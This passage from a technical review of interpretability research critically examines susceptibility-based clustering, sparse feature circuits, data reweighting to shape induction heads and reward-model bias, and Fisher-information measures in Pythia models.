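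No SAEs were available for Pythia-14M, so Gordon and colleagues used SAE features from three middle layers of Pythia-70M, 32,768 per layer. They took up to 30 predictions from each cluster and ran Pythia-70M on the 60 tokens around each one. They counted a feature as active on the target token if its activation there was at least 0.1 and no lower than the 90th percentile for the passage. A feature matched the cluster if it was active on at least 80% of the predictions.

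Of the 510 clusters, 259 (50.8%) matched an SAE feature. Gordon and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from this rate. Several SAE features are usually active on any token, but the clustering assigns each prediction to at most one cluster, so a cluster and a feature can both be sound without matching. The difference between the two models may also have affected the rate.

To interpret 50.8%, we would want to know how often a match would occur by chance. As a baseline, Gordon and colleagues checked how often each matched feature was active on predictions from 20 other clusters, and the rate was usually below 5%. This shows that most of the features are specific, but it doesn't measure how many matches the method would find for groups formed without susceptibilities.

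Random groups would be too easy a comparison, since a specific feature is unlikely to be active on 80% of a random mixture of tokens. A better comparison would use groups that share only a next token, such as 30 commas from anywhere in the Pile. Many SAE features respond to particular tokens, so such groups might match often. If they matched half the time, the match rate for clusters would be little evidence about the roles of tokens. The most informative test would take clusters that separate two uses of one token and check whether the features that match one use stay inactive on the other.

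Another reason for caution is that one feature in the published list of matches, number 18262 in layer 4, matches clusters for hyphens in dates, phrases such as "don't", and line breaks in legal documents. It might respond to something these have in common, but it is hard to see what. Several of the clusters for "and" also match a single feature, so the 259 matches involve fewer than 259 features.

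Even a specific match might not show that the model has learned something. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with random weights. In many settings, these SAEs scored about as well as SAEs trained on the real models at reconstructing activations and on automated tests of feature interpretability. One possible reason is that an untrained transformer still passes on information about the current token, which would be enough to produce clear features for brackets and commas. Gordon and colleagues could check this by repeating their comparison with an SAE from an untrained Pythia-70M.

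### Larger models and random noise

If a cluster reflects a real pattern in the text, other models trained on that text should also respond to it. Gordon and colleagues estimated susceptibilities for the same predictions in five larger Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. They built a new graph for each model and measured the conductance of the original clusters in it. The conductance was significantly below 1 in every model, while random sets had a conductance of about 1.

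This is good evidence that the clusters aren't specific to one small model. It is weaker evidence that larger models distinguish the same roles, because the Pythia models share a tokenizer and training data, and predictions of the same token might stay close together in all of them. Sets of asterisks chosen without regard to role would be a stricter baseline than random sets.

Clustering the larger models directly produced fewer clusters:

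| Parameters in the Pythia model | Clusters | Components |
|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 510 | 32 |
| 31 million | 358 | 56 |
| 70 million | 254 | 56 |
| 160 million | 311 | 158 |
| 410 million | 241 | 410 |
| 1.4 billion | 249 | 410 |

A larger model should distinguish more patterns, so the drop probably reflects the method and not the models. Gordon and colleagues suggest that SGLD may sample larger models less accurately, that distances become noisier with more components, and that responses to more modes may blur the boundaries between clusters. Most of the patterns they found in the larger models had already appeared in Pythia-14M. As a remedy, they suggest learning a dictionary of features from the susceptibilities, much as SAEs do from activations.

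They also tested whether sampling needs to favour weight settings with low loss. Setting nβ to zero removes that preference, so the sampler adds random noise to the trained weights, while the rest of the calculation stays the same. On Pythia-14M, this produced 288 clusters, which were smaller on average than the normal version's (567 predictions against 976) and contained less varied tokens. Unlike the normal version, the noise version didn't separate opening from closing quotation marks.

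So favouring low loss seems to help with the finer distinctions. But 288 is more than half of 510, and more than the normal method found in three of the larger models. The number of clusters is therefore a poor measure of how much the method reveals about a model.

### Clustering predictions by their gradients

Clustering predictions does not require choosing a behaviour first, and each cluster can serve as a dataset for circuit discovery. Gordon and colleagues do not trace circuits for their clusters, but other researchers had already combined clustering with circuit discovery, using an earlier clustering method.

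In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) tried to explain why larger models improve so smoothly. They proposed that models learn many separate skills, called quanta, and learn the most frequently useful ones first. To look for these skills in a real model, they grouped predictions with similar gradients. A prediction's gradient lists how much its loss would change if each weight changed slightly. If the model uses the same parts for two predictions, their gradients should be large for the same weights.

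They chose 10,000 tokens to which the 70-million-parameter Pythia model gave a probability of at least 90%. They left out predictions the model could make by copying a repeated phrase, because these are very common and clustered badly. For every pair of predictions, they measured the angle between the gradients, ignoring their lengths. For example, gradients of (3, 1, 0) and (6, 2, 0) point in the same direction and get the maximum similarity, while (3, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 5) are at right angles. They then used a standard clustering algorithm to divide the predictions into 400 groups.

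Many groups made sense. One contained predictions of different numbers that each continued a numbered sequence. Most groups contained predictions of only one token, but usually for a consistent reason. The researchers also tried the method on a small network trained on 500 artificial subtasks, where they knew which subtask each example belonged to. Examples from the same subtask had more similar gradients on average, but the cluster sizes didn't accurately reflect how common the subtasks were.

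Gradients and susceptibilities both describe how a prediction's loss depends on the weights. The gradient describes this only at the trained weights and gives one number for each of about 19 million weights. Susceptibilities average over nearby settings of the weights and give one number per component, so the table has far fewer columns, but each column takes much more computation. Gordon and colleagues note that the two would be formally related if the loss had no flat directions. Both methods found a cluster for line breaks in fixed-width text.

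Michaud and colleagues describe their own method as "neither very principled nor scalable". It assumes that each prediction depends on a single skill, which they consider unlikely. They also point out that a cluster doesn't show how the model performs the skill and only provides examples for further study.

### From a cluster to a circuit

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, took that next step by building circuits from SAE features instead of whole heads or neurons. They trained SAEs on the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream in every layer of Pythia-70M. As in attribution graphs, error nodes represent whatever the SAEs fail to reconstruct.

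For their clusters, the procedure was:

1. Collect predictions from the Pile that the model gets right with high confidence, leaving out those that only repeat an earlier pair of tokens.
2. Group them by the model's internal state. The researchers tried several inputs for this step, including activations, SAE features, the estimated effects of each, and gradients. With gradients, they clustered 100,000 predictions at once.
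3. For every prediction in a cluster, estimate how much the loss would change if each feature's activation were zero. They used gradients at ten points between the actual activation and zero, because real ablations would take too long.
4. Add up each feature's effects over the positions in the text, then average over the cluster.
5. Keep the features whose average effect exceeds a threshold, and do the same for the connections between them.

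Natural text has no matched alternative to patch in, which is why this procedure compares each activation with zero.

The pipeline produced thousands of circuits without anyone specifying a behaviour. One is for cluster 382, where the model continues a numbered sequence, such as "Chapter 1 … Chapter 2 … Chapter 3 … Chapter". Features in early layers detect particular number tokens, such as "3", and later features also respond to other forms of the number, such as "iii" and "Three".

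Two kinds of attention feature then contribute to the answer. Narrow induction features activate when the text that came before a particular number appears again, and they carry that number forward. Succession features map many different numbers and letters to the next one in order. Together they activate a feature in the last layer that raises the probability of "4" after "3" in lists of this kind.

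Cluster 475 also looked like a single skill, predicting "to" before a verb. Its circuit contains two routes. One detects words that "to" can follow directly, as in "They were excited to". The other detects an object that comes in between, as in "They asked us to". The two routes affect the output separately in the last layer without fully merging.

### How faithful the circuits are

Marks and colleagues give no faithfulness scores for the circuits they found from clusters, and describe evaluating these clusters and circuits as an important open problem. They did test circuits for four hand-chosen kinds of subject–verb agreement. Fewer than 100 nodes were enough to explain most of the model's performance, while it took about 1,500 neurons to explain half.

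The researchers measured these faithfulness scores only from layer 2 onwards, because features in earlier layers tend to respond to specific words that might not occur in the test sentences. Part of the performance also depends on error nodes, which nobody can interpret. Removing the error nodes in the residual stream severely disrupted the model.

A circuit small enough to interpret may leave out most of the behaviour. The researchers wanted to label every node in the circuit for agreement across a relative clause, as in "The athlete that the managers like", so they raised the threshold until only 86 nodes remained. That circuit had a faithfulness of 0.21. The circuits for clusters 382 and 475 are also small enough to label by hand, so they may be just as incomplete.

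An experiment on bias provides better evidence that features in these circuits matter. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier on biographies of male professors and female nurses, so that it could use either profession or gender to tell them apart. They found a circuit of 67 features for it, judged 55 of them irrelevant to profession, and ablated those. On a balanced set of biographies, the classifier's accuracy at identifying profession rose from 61.9% to 88.5%. The accuracy with which its answers tracked gender fell from 87.4% to 54.0%, close to the 50% expected by chance. The researchers had correctly predicted the effect of the intervention from what the features seemed to represent. But they had chosen this task themselves, so the result supports feature circuits in general more than circuits built from clusters.

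### What the clusters and the circuits each contributed

Clustering supplied both the behaviour to study and the examples of it. A researcher might have thought of studying numbered sequences, since people had already studied succession and induction in attention heads, but would have been less likely to choose the prediction of "to". In either case, the researcher would have had to write or collect suitable texts, which the clustering collected automatically.

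Only the circuits showed how the model makes these predictions. A reader could have noticed two kinds of sentence among the examples in cluster 475, but could not have told from them whether the model treats the two kinds differently, as the circuit suggests it does. In cluster 382, sorting the examples could not have revealed that the model combines copying with counting up by one, because both contribute to the same prediction.

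Predictions were grouped by the model's internal state to collect those that use the same mechanism, but the circuits also showed that the cluster in each of the two published examples contained more than one. Averaging effects over a mixed cluster gives a circuit that contains all the mechanisms, and a high faithfulness score wouldn't reveal the mixture, as with Rai and colleagues' combined dataset. Marks and colleagues noticed it because they could read the individual features. Rai and colleagues' later method may reduce the problem, because its clustering relies on the same information as the circuit search.

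It isn't clear how often a cluster of predictions leads to a circuit that makes sense. Marks and colleagues published thousands of circuits but fully labelled only two that came from clusters, and they don't report how many others they examined or how many of those made no sense. To support the claim that clustering leads to mechanisms, we would want a random sample of clusters, a faithfulness score for each circuit, and a count of the failures.

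The clusters from susceptibilities would allow a more specific test, because they imply that the model treats particular groups of predictions differently. A researcher could find one circuit for asterisks that mean multiplication and another for asterisks that mark italics, then run each circuit on the other's examples. If both circuits worked equally well on both sets of examples, the two clusters would not reflect separate mechanisms, even if their susceptibilities were far apart.

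## Reweighting training data to strengthen or weaken a module

If researchers know which data a module responds to, they should be able to strengthen the module by training on more of that data and weaken it by training on less. George Wang and Daniel Murfet turned this idea into a method in *Patterning* (January 2026). They choose a change in the model's responses, calculate which change in the training data should produce it, and train new models on the altered data.

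### From a target to a change in the data

Let μ be the list of quantities to control, such as the average of φ_C for each head, and let dh be a list of small changes in how much each kind of text counts during training. A susceptibility is the rate at which one entry of μ changes with one entry of h, so to first order, and leaving out the factor nβ,

dμ = χ dh.

Here χ is the response matrix turned on its side, with a row for each head and a column for each data pattern.

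Wang and Murfet fix the target dμ and solve for dh. There are usually far more data patterns than heads, so many solutions exist, and they take the one with the smallest sum of squares. It can be found in three steps:

1. Split any solution into two parts at right angles: a combination of the rows of χ, and a remainder that χ turns into zero.
2. The remainder has no effect on μ and only makes dh larger, so the smallest solution leaves it out. That solution therefore has the form χᵀc for some list of numbers c.
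3. Substituting this into the first equation gives χχᵀc = dμ. If no row of χ is a combination of the others, c = (χχᵀ)⁻¹dμ.

The smallest change is therefore

dh = χᵀ(χχᵀ)⁻¹dμ = χ⁺dμ,

where χ⁺ is called the Moore–Penrose pseudo-inverse. It exists even when the rows aren't independent, and χ⁺dμ then comes as close to the target as the data allow.

The singular value decomposition shows how the rule works by writing χ as a sum of terms σuvᵀ, each pairing a pattern across heads, u, with a data pattern, v. The u are orthogonal to one another, as are the v, so changing the data along one v moves the heads only along the matching u, by σ times as much. To move the heads along a single u, a researcher changes the data by v/σ. A small σ requires a large change in the data and magnifies any error in the estimate of σ.

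In the invented matrix from earlier, adding one unit of closing brackets moves C by 1 and D by −1, and adding one unit of digits does the reverse. The rule gets the first result by adding half a unit of brackets and removing half a unit of digits. The sum of squares of these changes is ½, compared with 1 for adding a full unit of brackets. But reweighting can't separate heads that respond identically, as A and B do, because any change to these data moves both by the same amount.

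### Speeding up and preventing the induction circuit

Wang and Murfet first applied the rule to the induction circuit in the 3-million-parameter model. Their target was PC2, so applying the rule meant reweighting the tokens according to their PC2 scores. Repeated phrases have strongly negative scores.

The researchers measured the susceptibilities of all 16 heads in the original trained model, on enough text for about 4,000 training steps. They then trained new models on this text for around 20,000 steps, repeating it several times and weighting each token's loss according to its PC2 score. Tokens scoring above 0 kept a weight of 1, tokens scoring below −2 got a weight of 0, 1, 2 or 4, and the weight changed gradually between those two scores. They trained four models for each setting. To measure the circuit directly, they tracked the induction heads' prefix-matching scores and how strongly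 the previous-token heads attended to the previous token.

| Weight on tokens below −2 | Induction heads | PC2's share of the variance (one model each) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Almost none form | 0.98% |
| 1 | Usually one, sometimes two | 2.96% |
| 2 | Form earlier, with higher scores | 2.88% |
| 4 | Form earlier, with higher scores; often three | 2.16% |

Previous-token heads followed a similar pattern. Wang and Murfet plot the scores over training but don't say how many steps earlier the circuit formed. PC2's share of the variance fell when they removed the repeated phrases but didn't rise when they gave those phrases extra weight, so it doesn't track the circuit's strength.

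The effect on the heads is clear, but the experiment only partially tests the rule. The full data pattern contrasts repeated phrases with word endings, and the researchers left the weights of word endings unchanged. They also took PC2 from the analysis of both layers together, where its loadings mainly separate layer 0 from layer 1. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the tokens that PC2 picks out than about its grouping of heads.

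Setting the weight to 0 also somewhat changed the heads' responses to word parts, word endings, numbers and opening brackets. The three models trained with weights other than 1 all had a higher loss on ordinary text than the model trained with a weight of 1, though the researchers compared only one model per weight.

### Simpler ways to change induction

A short program can find repeated phrases by marking every pair of tokens that has already occurred in a text. Wang and Murfet's measurements for this experiment took about 500 times as much computation as training the model. They report no comparison with the short program, which needs less computation, or with reweighting the same number of random tokens. Their result shows that the chosen tokens matter for the circuit, but it doesn't show that susceptibilities were needed to choose them.

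Other researchers have tried to influence copying with simple rules. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) describes training models with 1 and 2.8 billion parameters on text in which induction gives the wrong next token. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) describes replacing a small part of the training text with synthetic passages that repeat themselves, to encourage copying.

Chen, Luo and Pan's *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) provides the best evidence on whether measuring responses helps. They used classical influence functions, restricted to the weights of one head, to estimate how much each training sample contributed to that head's induction behaviour. In Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters, they then repeated or left out the most influential samples, at most 10% of the total, around the time the heads normally form. Repeating these samples made the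 heads form faster, and leaving them out slowed or suppressed their formation. Doing the same with random samples had little effect.

They also tried samples matched for repeated pairs and triples of tokens, but these worked less well than the influential samples. Choosing samples by measured response can therefore work better than choosing them by counting repeats, at least when the response is measured with an influence function. Nobody seems to have made the same comparison for susceptibilities.

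The most influential samples included XML, LaTeX and meaningless strings such as "AczgAczgAczg". Chen and colleagues had a language model describe the patterns in such samples and write programs to generate more of them. Adding text generated from patterns taken from the smallest model raised the 160-million-parameter model's induction score from 0.508 to 0.558 by the end of the test period. Using patterns taken from the 160-million-parameter model raised its score only to 0.521.

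These interventions changed when the heads formed more than whether they formed. The models' scores eventually reached similar levels, and induction still developed when the researchers masked 95% of the samples in the test period. But in *Patterning*, a weight of 0 almost prevented induction heads from forming. The two results are compatible because Wang and Murfet removed strong examples of repetition throughout training, while a random 5% of samples still contains plenty of repetition.

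### Shrinking one fin and growing another

Wang and Murfet changed the spacing fin by editing the training text by hand, without using susceptibilities to choose the edits. To shrink it, they replaced each run of spaces with a single space, or with a single newline if newlines followed. In a model trained on this text, the tokens that had formed the fin moved towards one end of the UMAP plot and spread out. Compared with the original model, this model had slightly worse loss on the original text but nearly the same loss on the edited text, so the damage was probably limited to runs of spaces.

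They also tried to create a fin by randomly replacing half of the closing braces in the training text with runs of 1 to 50 braces. The new model developed a fin of closing braces, arranged by how many closing braces came before each one. Its loss on ordinary text was almost unchanged.

Growing a predicted fin is more impressive than removing one, because many kinds of damage could destroy a fin. But the researchers plotted the new model's responses to text with long runs of braces and the original model's responses to text without them. To show that training created the fin, they would also need to plot the original model's responses to the text with long runs of braces.

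### Choosing between two algorithms

The next experiment used transformers that classify sequences of up to 40 brackets as correctly or incorrectly nested. The training data contained no sequences with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in the wrong order, such as "))((". A model could therefore get every training example right with either Nested, an algorithm that checks the order, or Equal-Count, which only compares the totals. The excluded sequences show which algorithm a model has learned, since Nested rejects them and Equal-Count accepts them.

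According to singular learning theory, if two solutions have the same loss, the posterior favours the one with the lower local learning coefficient (LLC). To leading order,

log(odds of Nested over Equal-Count) = (λ_Equal-Count − λ_Nested) log n,

where n is the number of training examples. With 200,000 examples, an LLC lower by ½ gives odds of √200,000, or about 447 to 1. Since susceptibilities track changes in the LLC, Wang and Murfet used them to look for examples that would raise one solution's LLC more than the other's.

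Here χ has only two rows, one for each solution. To favour Nested, the target lowers its LLC and raises that of Equal-Count by the same amount. If the two rows have equal length, the rule simplifies to

dh ∝ χ_Equal-Count − χ_Nested.

The researchers estimated this gap for 1,024 training sequences, using the three models closest to each solution out of 30 from an earlier study. Two types of sequence stood out, and both algorithms reject both types:

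- **Almost nested:** correctly nested except for two extra closing brackets at the end, as in "(())))". These should raise the LLC of Nested and so favour Equal-Count.
- **Almost equal:** the totals differ by two, and closing brackets are ahead for much of the sequence. These should raise the LLC of Equal-Count and so favour Nested.

They generated more sequences of each type, swapped them for some of the ordinary incorrect sequences, and trained 100 models on each dataset.

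| Training data | Average accuracy on excluded sequences |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.310 |
| More almost-nested sequences | 0.004 |
| More almost-equal sequences | 0.497 |

Both changes went in the predicted direction. With the almost-nested data, all 100 models learned Equal-Count, even though the added examples don't show which algorithm is right.

The explanation held for only one of the two changes. As predicted, the almost-nested data raised the LLC of Nested models and hardly affected that of Equal-Count models. But the almost-equal data lowered the LLC of both, and by more for Nested. Wang and Murfet suggest that the changes were too large for a linear approximation. They were large, since the almost-equal dataset lost about two-thirds of its original incorrect sequences. The experiment also included no comparison with other near-misses, such as sequences whose totals differ by two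 regardless of order, so we can't tell how much the susceptibilities helped.

### Biases in reward models

Wang and colleagues applied the rule to a much larger model in *Patterning in Practice* (September 2026). A reward model scores possible responses to a prompt, and developers use these scores to train chatbots. It learns from pairs of responses, one better and one worse. Reward models tend to prefer long, heavily formatted responses, partly because the better response in a training pair is often the longer one.

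They trained Gemma 2 9B as a reward model on 74,508 pairs and measured its bias with a benchmark called RM-Bench. In the benchmark's Easy comparisons, the correct response is longer or more heavily formatted than the wrong one. In Normal comparisons the styles match, and in Hard ones the wrong response has the richer style. The quantities to control were the losses on these three sets, and the target was to raise the Easy loss and lower the other two. Pair j then received the weight

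ρⱼ = 1 + α(χ⁺dμ)ⱼ,

where α sets the strength of the intervention. For the 5.3% of pairs with negative weights, the researchers swapped the better and worse responses and made the weight positive. A second version set separate targets for 15 combinations of subject and difficulty. The table shows average accuracy over five training runs:

| Training data | Easy | Normal | Hard | Overall | RewardBench 2 |
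|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | 66.9% | 77.4% |
| Reweighted, 3 targets | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% | 66.4% | 76.0% |
| Reweighted, 15 targets | 82.0% | 71.2% | 52.6% | 68.6% | 73.1% |

With three targets, the accuracy gap between Easy and Hard comparisons shrank from 45 to 17 percentage points, while overall accuracy barely changed. Accuracy on Hard comparisons rose by 36.0 points for general chat but only 0.3 for code.

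The researchers took their targets from RM-Bench and also used it as the main test, which favours the method. RewardBench 2 is a separate benchmark, but they consulted it when choosing their settings. SteerRM, another method, needs no retraining and instead suppresses formatting-related features while the reward model runs. It improved Hard accuracy by up to 13.2 points, compared with 14.2 here, though on a different reward model.

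Wang and colleagues also tried reweighting pairs by length alone. In a single run, Hard accuracy rose to 72.0%, but Easy fell to 46.3% and RewardBench 2 dropped by 9.4 points. The comparison puts this simpler method at a disadvantage. If the better response's length minus the worse one's was one standard deviation above the mean, the pair got a weight of about −1.5, while most of the susceptibility-based weights were between 0.4 and 1.5. The researchers tuned the strength of their own method but not of this one, and they acknowledge that a weaker version might do better.

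The worst side effect was on harmless questions that sound dangerous, where answering is right and refusing is wrong. With three targets, accuracy on the Easy versions of these questions fell from 96.3% to 52.2%. Wang and colleagues suspected the cause was 2,112 training pairs in which a full answer was preferred to a short refusal, because the method had given these pairs an average weight of only 0.27. When they set those weights back to 1 and retrained, accuracy recovered to 83.0%, and the improvement on Hard comparisons remained. The 15-target version mostly avoided the problem but did worse on RewardBench 2.

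The weights computed for the 9-billion-parameter Gemma also raised Hard accuracy by 16.0 points in a 2-billion-parameter Gemma and by 13.6 in a 27-billion-parameter one, but by only 2.8 in Llama 3.1 8B. This transfer helps justify using about 2,000 GPU-hours to measure the susceptibilities. It also suggests that the weights depend more on the data and on what the Gemma models share than on the internal details of one model.

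### Whether ordinary training follows the prediction

The equation dμ = χ dh holds for small changes in the data near a trained model, but the experiments involved training new models with ordinary optimisers on heavily changed data. *Patterning* treats the resemblance between ordinary training and the posterior as a hypothesis with some support. In the reward-model study, the shifts required by the equation were about as large as the losses. Wang and colleagues accept that, for shifts this large, the theory gives only a direction for the intervention, and that the intervention's success is an empirical finding.

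Other experiments suggest that the direction can be useful. Hitchcock and colleagues made a correct prediction about sparser grids, but they used a susceptibility restricted to cells that had to be occupied for a connected path to exist. The susceptibility for all cells mainly reflected how well the model fitted the mixture of sparse and dense grids. In *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025), losses on different repeated sequences became correlated across the posterior just after induction heads began to form in ordinary training. This timing fits the hypothesis, but it doesn't test a prediction about changed data.

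A more direct approach is to change something, continue training and measure the effect. Truong (2026), in *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence*, did this with a one-layer transformer learning modular addition. Starting from 114 checkpoints across 20 runs, Truong tripled the weight decay, a penalty on large weights, for 200 steps, and trained a control copy of each checkpoint on the same batches without this change. The response was the difference between the two copies' log test losses after 500 steps. Truong measured it three times per checkpoint, using different batches.

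If a response belongs to the checkpoint, it should vary much more between checkpoints than between repeats. After 500 steps, the variance between checkpoints was 0.1334 and the variance between repeats was 0.0094, so checkpoints accounted for

0.1334 / (0.1334 + 0.0094) = 93%

of the total. This share fell to 59% after 1,000 steps and 53% after 2,000. Responses to a change in training can therefore be measured reliably, but the details of later training soon add a lot of noise.

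Truong then tested whether 15 measurements of a checkpoint's weights, activations and gradients could predict its response. Within a run, they helped to predict which checkpoints would respond more than that run's average. Truong also tested whether they helped to match checkpoints from different runs that would respond alike. They seemed to improve the matches by 16.1%, but 30% of placebo tests, which shuffled the part of the measurements that simple quantities such as loss couldn't predict, did at least as well. This test would have detected a strong signal but could have missed a weak one.

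Truong changed the optimiser instead of the data and measured the whole network instead of its components, so the study doesn't test susceptibilities, but it does show how to test them. Researchers could continue training from one checkpoint with slightly different token weights, repeat this with different batches, and compare each head's actual change with the change χ predicts. They would need to check separately whether the same predictions work in another run. *Patterning* transferred token weights from one model to others with different random starting points, but it didn't predict how much each head would change.

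### What only an internal intervention could show

Most of these experiments don't test a module. Neither the bracket-task study nor the reward-model study groups components. The susceptibilities in the first describe whole models, and the targets in the second are losses on a benchmark.

The induction experiment comes closer, because previous-token and induction heads both weakened when repeated phrases were given less weight in training, as we would expect if they belong to a module that depends on those phrases. Chen and colleagues provide more specific evidence. The samples that mattered most for one induction head affected other induction heads about ten times as strongly as they affected the remaining heads, and adding or removing those samples changed the other induction heads too.

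However, heads can depend on the same data without working together. Removing repeated phrases could weaken two heads that each learned from them separately, even if neither used the other's output. To test for a connection, researchers could keep the data unchanged, prevent the previous-token heads from learning, and check whether induction heads still form. In a trained model, they could use path patching between the two types of head.

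Reweighting also can't isolate what a module does, because it changes the whole network. When Chen and colleagues strengthened induction heads through the data, the models also became better at using earlier text, and weakening the heads had the opposite effect. The researchers treat this as causal evidence that the heads support the ability, but concede that a hidden common cause could explain both changes. For example, repetitive data might improve other components that also use earlier text. Ablating the induction heads in a trained model avoids this problem because the other components keep their weights.

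## Tests against mechanisms established by other means

Testing a response-based method properly requires a mechanism established without it. In November 2026, Ethan Ji, Wei Wang and Yizhou Sun provided one in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*. They traced a circuit in Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion parameters, using interventions alone. Separately, they measured how strongly the model's predictions depend on each component's weights, and compared these measurements with the circuit.

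### A bracket circuit in Pythia-1B

The model reads a string of nested brackets, such as "( [ ] (", and has to close the most recent bracket that is still open. A program would track the open brackets in a list called a stack, adding each bracket when it opens and removing it when it closes. Researchers can calculate what the stack should contain at every position, so they can check whether a component carries that information.

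Pythia-1B is only moderately good at the task. With four kinds of bracket, its most probable next token was the right closing bracket at 59.5% of the positions tested. Most of its errors were opening brackets, which are usually legal too. Among the four closing brackets alone, it ranked the right one first 86% of the time.

Ji and colleagues ablated each of the model's 128 attention heads and 16 MLP blocks in turn. They also started from an ablated model and restored components until they had recovered 80% of the logit difference between the right closing bracket and a wrong one. Path patching, attention patterns and probes then helped them assign roles to 26 components in five stages:

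| Stage | Components | Role |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | All 8 heads and the MLP block in layer 0 | Encode the current bracket |
| 2 | 3 heads in layers 1 and 2, MLP blocks in layers 1–5 | Update the stack |
| 3 | 5 heads in layers 7, 9 and 14 | Read which type of bracket has to close |
| 4 | MLP block in layer 11 | Turn that type into a closing bracket |
| 5 | MLP blocks in layers 13–15 | Shape the final prediction |

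The main check tested what these components pass on. The researchers identified a 24-dimensional subspace of the activations that represents the stack and removed it from the outputs of the components that write to it. Accuracy on new strings fell from 61.4% to 14.8%. Removing random subspaces of the same size left accuracy between 58.4% and 62.6%. Accuracy fell to 39.3% when the researchers removed from 15 components a three-dimensional subspace that represents the answer.

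They also ran the reverse test, keeping only the parts of 24 components' outputs that represent the token, the stack, the position or the answer. The model retained 76% of its logit difference. This suggests that these variables account for most of what the 24 components contribute, but it isn't a faithfulness score for the circuit alone, because the remaining components ran normally.

### What Fisher information measures

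Fisher information measures how quickly a model's predictions change as its weights change. If one weight moves by a small amount u, the KL divergence between the old and new predictions is about ½Fu², where F is the Fisher information for that weight. A change of 0.1 produces a divergence of 0.02 if F = 4, but only 0.00005 if F = 0.01. For many weights, F becomes a matrix, and its trace is the sum of the Fisher information for each weight.

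This is closely related to the LLC, which is roughly a count of the weights that the data constrain. If the loss is a simple bowl around the trained weights, the usual estimate of the LLC is

½ Σ cμᵢ / (1 + cμᵢ),

where μᵢ is the Fisher information in direction i, and c = nβ/γ depends on the researcher's sampling settings. Take two directions with Fisher information of 4 and 0.01. When c is 0.01, the first contributes 0.019 and the second almost nothing, so the estimate is close to ½c times the trace. When c is 1,000, they contribute 0.50 and 0.45, so the estimate is close to a count of the two directions, at one half each. A component with a few very sensitive directions could therefore rank above another at small c and below it at large c.

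Ji and colleagues expected a component's Fisher information to track the effect of ablating it. Both depend on how sensitive the later layers are to the component's output. If those layers respond strongly, small changes to the component's weights matter more, and so does removing its output. The match need not be exact, since ablation makes one large change in one direction, while the Fisher trace adds up the effects of small changes in all directions.

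### How well the two measurements match

At the end of training, the LLC estimates of the 144 components had a rank correlation of 0.64 with the effects of ablating them. The correlation was 0.51 among the heads and 0.80 among the MLP blocks, so it isn't only due to MLP blocks being much larger than heads. These estimates used c = 10 and ranked the components almost exactly as the Fisher trace did (rank correlation 0.997), so the Fisher trace alone would have given much the same result.

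On natural text containing brackets, the correlation was only 0.16, and among heads it was slightly negative. The researchers identified the circuit only on artificial strings, and the correlation might be weaker on natural text because the model uses a different mechanism there. But removing the stack subspace lowered accuracy on natural text from 83.6% to 58.2%, so at least part of the mechanism seems to carry over. The natural sample was also small, with 177 closing brackets compared with 5,493 in the artificial strings.

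The way the weight changes are scaled matters about as much as the choice of text. In the main comparison, the researchers scaled each change to the typical size of the weights being changed. When they used the same absolute size for every weight instead, the correlation rose to 0.86 on artificial strings and 0.56 on natural text. Neither method is obviously right, and reporting only the second would suggest a much closer match.

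### A trend shared by the whole model

The researchers also measured the Fisher information and ablation effect of every component at 154 checkpoints. For each component, they correlated the changes in Fisher information between neighbouring checkpoints with the changes in ablation effect, after adjusting for the model's loss, the size of the weights and the training step. The median correlation was 0.51, and 97% of components had a positive correlation.

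At first sight this looks like good evidence that Fisher information follows what each component does. But if most components become more influential at the same time and more sensitive at the same time, any component's sensitivity will correlate with any other's influence. To check, Ji and colleagues replaced each component's own ablation effects with the median across the model, or with those of a random other component. They repeated this for two other measures:

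| Measure of a component | Its own ablation effects | Median effects across the model | A random other component's effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher trace | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| Sensitivity to rescaling its output | 0.97 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| LLC estimate at very large c | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.08 |

For the Fisher trace, the model-wide median worked as well as the component's own effects. Some of the signal is specific to individual components, because 82% of them matched their own effects better than they typically matched another component's, but most of the 0.51 reflects a shared trend.

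This is partly because a component's Fisher information can change even when the component itself doesn't. The researchers combined weights from different checkpoints to find the source of each change in the trace. On average, later layers accounted for 44% of the change, earlier layers for 35%, and the component's own weights for 21%. Late in training, the trace rose for most components because their inputs changed, while changes in their own weights would typically have lowered it.

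The other two measures are more specific. Rescaling a component's output by a few percent predicts the full ablation well, but this is expected because the rescaling is nearly a small ablation itself. The LLC estimate at large c had a median correlation of 0.47 for the 118 components outside the circuit, but 0.09 for the 26 inside it. The researchers suggest that circuit components grow stronger along directions the data already constrain, which doesn't increase the number of constrained directions.

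Studies that follow susceptibilities through training could have the same problem. If a component's response to repeated phrases rises while the induction circuit forms, we would want to know whether its responses to other text and the responses of unrelated components also rise. The first principal component in the small language model shows how much of a response can be common to every head.

### Redundant heads and interacting pairs

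The eight heads in layer 0 of Pythia-1B can largely substitute for one another, much like the backup heads in GPT-2 small. At training step 32,000, ablating all eight together lowered the logit difference by 2.80, from about 3.55. The changes from ablating them one at a time summed to only 0.08, and the absolute values of those changes summed to 0.46.

Ji and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a model whose output is a + b − ab, where a and b both equal 1. Setting either to zero leaves the output at 1, but setting both to zero gives 0. If b stays at 1, the output doesn't depend on a, so any measure that varies a alone will detect no effect.

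The heads behaved similarly. Changes in the sum of their Fisher traces had a correlation of 0.71 with changes in the sum of their individual ablation effects. The sum of the Fisher traces had a correlation of only 0.03 with the effect of ablating all eight heads together, which is no better than chance.

Susceptibilities should miss redundant components too, because φ_C varies one component's weights and holds the rest at their trained values. In the toy model, φ_C is always zero for both a and b, so their susceptibilities are also zero. Two redundant components could therefore be missing from a response matrix even though the model fails without both. Varying them together would reveal them, but the researcher would first have to guess which components to vary.

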